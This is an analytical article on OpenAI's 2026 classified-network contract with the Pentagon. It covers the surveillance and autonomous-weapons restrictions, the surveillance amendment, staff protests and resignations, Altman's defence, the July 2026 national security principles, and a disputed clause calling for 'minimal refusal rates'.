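Anthropic refused to sign a contract extension for classified networks unless the extension banned the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge overturned that decision in August.

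Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks that same day, hours after an all-hands staff meeting. Altman had just said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines. It then emerged that he had been negotiating his own contract, according to Gold in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*.

The next day, OpenAI announced three restrictions in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and published part of the underlying contract.

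| Announced restriction | What the published contract text barred |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities |

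Outside the contract's restrictions, the Pentagon could use the models "for all lawful purposes". Critics objected that the restrictions might bar only what was already illegal, and The Intercept concluded that the deal allowed any use the government considered legal. The published wording on weapons supports the critics. The contract cites a Pentagon directive that does not ban autonomous weapons but requires testing and "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

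OpenAI replied that later changes in the law would not loosen the contract. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said that "applicable law" meant the law at the time of signing. She argued that naming existing laws and policies gave more assurance, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, January 2023, but puts no date on the phrase about cases where law or policy "requires human control". If the Pentagon dropped such a requirement next year, the two sides could interpret that phrase differently. Even if the law at signing governs, the contract still allows any use that was legal in February 2026.

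The company's better answer was technical. It would run the models only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controlled, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would follow the work. Mulligan said that such controls were often more reliable than contract clauses, which makes sense because a filter can stop a request before it causes harm. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract did not allow. That restriction rules out a drone that carries an OpenAI model and keeps hunting after it loses contact with its base, but a model on a distant server could still pick a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters to prevent this, and it has not explained whether it could set them to block something the contract permits.

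### The surveillance amendment

US agencies can buy personal information about Americans from data brokers, and the first version of the contract left a gap here because bought data might not count as "private information". In practice, this gap mattered more than the theoretical argument about future law. An analyst could give a model purchased location records and ask it to work out where thousands of people live, worship and see a doctor, and much of this may be legal.

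On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking or monitoring them with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, and said the update addressed this. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* quotes the statement.

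The amendment weakens the critics' objection, because it appears to forbid something the law may allow. But it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so information about Americans that turns up in a search for foreigners might not be covered. Gold pointed out that the new wording did not mention autonomous weapons.

### The staff response

Before OpenAI announced its deal, employees of Google and OpenAI had begun signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the number of signers at just over 200 on 27 February. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reported that 96 OpenAI employees signed before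 the announcement.

The joint total later came close to 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, but the number of OpenAI signers may hardly have grown. The highest available count is 98, from a reader's post in a forum thread, *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*. This is weak evidence, and the final number is unconfirmed. If it is roughly right, most of the later signers came from Google. More OpenAI staff, 394 in all, signed another petition, Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

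The 96 made their request before OpenAI announced the contract, so they were not judging its terms. Some may have decided afterwards that the three restrictions gave them what they had asked for, but others did not. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and Fortune (2026) reported that the post had nearly 500,000 views. McLaughlin also said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds.

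Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety, wanted "independent legal counsel" to examine the amended wording, and shared legal analyses for and against OpenAI's reading of it. OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety employees that autumn. Their letter about the dismissals concerns open debate and work with outside safety organisations, and the firings have no known connection to the Pentagon contract. But the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which contrasts sharply with McLaughlin's description in March.

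Kalinowski announced her resignation on 7 March, five days after the amendment, so the new wording evidently did not satisfy her. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* quotes her view that AI "has an important role in national security". She complained that OpenAI had not taken enough time before agreeing to put its models on classified networks, and she was concerned about lethal autonomy and surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight. She planned to keep working on "responsible physical AI", according to Marx (2026).

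Other employees were more sympathetic to the deal. One told Gold anonymously that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government in its competition with China, but felt the company had rushed an important contract. Some were annoyed that outsiders treated Anthropic as heroic after it had worked for years with the Pentagon and Palantir. The Information reported that Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff who had focused on AI safety, joined Altman and Mulligan in explaining the deal to worried colleagues. Many employees, including vice-presidents and heads of department, also signed a separate letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's designation. Signers could also support OpenAI's contract, since Altman himself opposed the designation.

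In December 2024, some employees objected to any militarisation of AI, but the best-known critics in 2026 mostly asked for more time, firmer wording or a lawyer's opinion.

### Altman's defence

Altman called the deal rushed and wrote that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", but he defended the decision to make it. He said that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. He also argued that the government should work with companies that enforce safety standards, because it might otherwise turn to ones with fewer protections.

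Altman suggested that Anthropic had wanted more operational control than OpenAI did, and said people should be "terrified" of leaving the most important ethical judgments to a private company, Gizmodo reported. At an all-hands meeting on 3 March, he told staff that OpenAI could not weigh in on individual uses of its technology, such as by judging which military operations were good or bad.

This argument is persuasive about single operations, because an OpenAI engineer is unelected and badly placed to judge whether an air strike is justified. It is less persuasive about the terms of sale. Any supplier may refuse to sell for certain purposes, and OpenAI did so through its three restrictions, so Altman could not consistently hold that a company should have no say in how the military uses its models.

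The line between the two is also blurry in practice. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank 40 buildings by military value. OpenAI does not need to know which of them the officer will bomb, but someone at the company has to decide whether its filters should allow such requests, and that decision affects every operation that depends on them.

### The National Security Principles of July 2026

OpenAI published a set of principles for this kind of decision on 8 July. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes company-wide listening sessions and the involvement of employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. OpenAI also hired David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, to help run the process and give an independent view. The consultation was more orderly than the scramble in February, but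 OpenAI did not publish what employees said or what it changed in response.

OpenAI ruled out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. Some of these limits are usefully specific. For example, a model may not determine by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, and a government may not use the technology to retaliate against people for exercising their rights.

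The rules on force are looser than the February announcement had suggested. OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of a system's use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but not to approve each action it takes. For example, an officer might authorise a system to attack radar trucks inside a 20-kilometre square for six hours, and the system might then find and hit three of them. Many people would call that an autonomous weapon, but the principles could allow it, after close review, if the officer understood the system and could stop it.

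OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its February restrictions. They fit the contract, which bars the models from directing autonomous weapons only where some rule requires human control, but are much harder to reconcile with the unqualified version of that restriction, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which the company repeated on the day it published the principles.

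Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" either, although the January 2024 usage policy probably ruled it out. Reviewers must consider what part the model plays, how close it comes to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. The voice-control work for drone swarms that Bloomberg reported in February would probably pass review, since the model was only meant to translate a commander's orders.

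OpenAI also gave up the distinction between offensive and defensive work, which its executives had relied on in December 2024 when they assured staff that the Anduril work was defensive. It now holds that the same operation may count as either, depending on its purpose and context, and for that reason the principles exclude neither. Some employees had criticised the label "defensive" as vague on similar grounds, but they saw the vagueness as a reason for caution.

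OpenAI moved towards its critics on another of the 2024 complaints, that Washington arms authoritarian allies. It conceded that some important US partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and promised to weigh their human rights records and legal oversight as well as their strategic value, without excluding any country.

Decisions under the principles are supposed to build up like case law, and OpenAI promised to share these precedents with its staff as far as law and secrecy allow. Employees may therefore learn how the company settled a hard case, but OpenAI has not promised them a vote on it. OpenAI leaves oversight of the government to public bodies. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offered such bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for the company's products.

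### The contract files and the refusal clause

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract files, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. OpenAI had presented its engineers as a safeguard, and they may be one, but their job under the amendment is to help the military use the system, which gives them little reason to look for grounds to stop its use. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", redacted in full. The files released for Google and xAI contain no such section, which counts slightly in OpenAI's favour.

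In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll to advise on national security, two months after he left his post as US Army secretary (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

The most disputed page in the files defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise air strikes, so a military customer has reason to want fewer refusals. Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. That may go too far, because a model could answer nearly all ordinary military requests and still refuse to help with mass surveillance. But the clause makes no such exception, and in February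 OpenAI had said it would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the language in a draft, but OpenAI rejected it and the signed contract left it out. Some evidence weighs against this account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received bore a draft marking. A separate form, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to a contract version with the same number, P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

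None of this proves the denial is false. Two versions of a document can have the same number during negotiations, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. Evans's statement was also categorical, which would be a foolish risk if the signed page contradicted it. The Pentagon's statement was narrower. Its spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract, which would be true even if a superseded version had contained it.

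The final text would settle the question. The Justice Department lawyer promised to provide the correct document but gave no date, and the Pentagon is not known to have released it since. The 27 February agreement has a section under the same Mission Models heading, but all of its text is blacked out.
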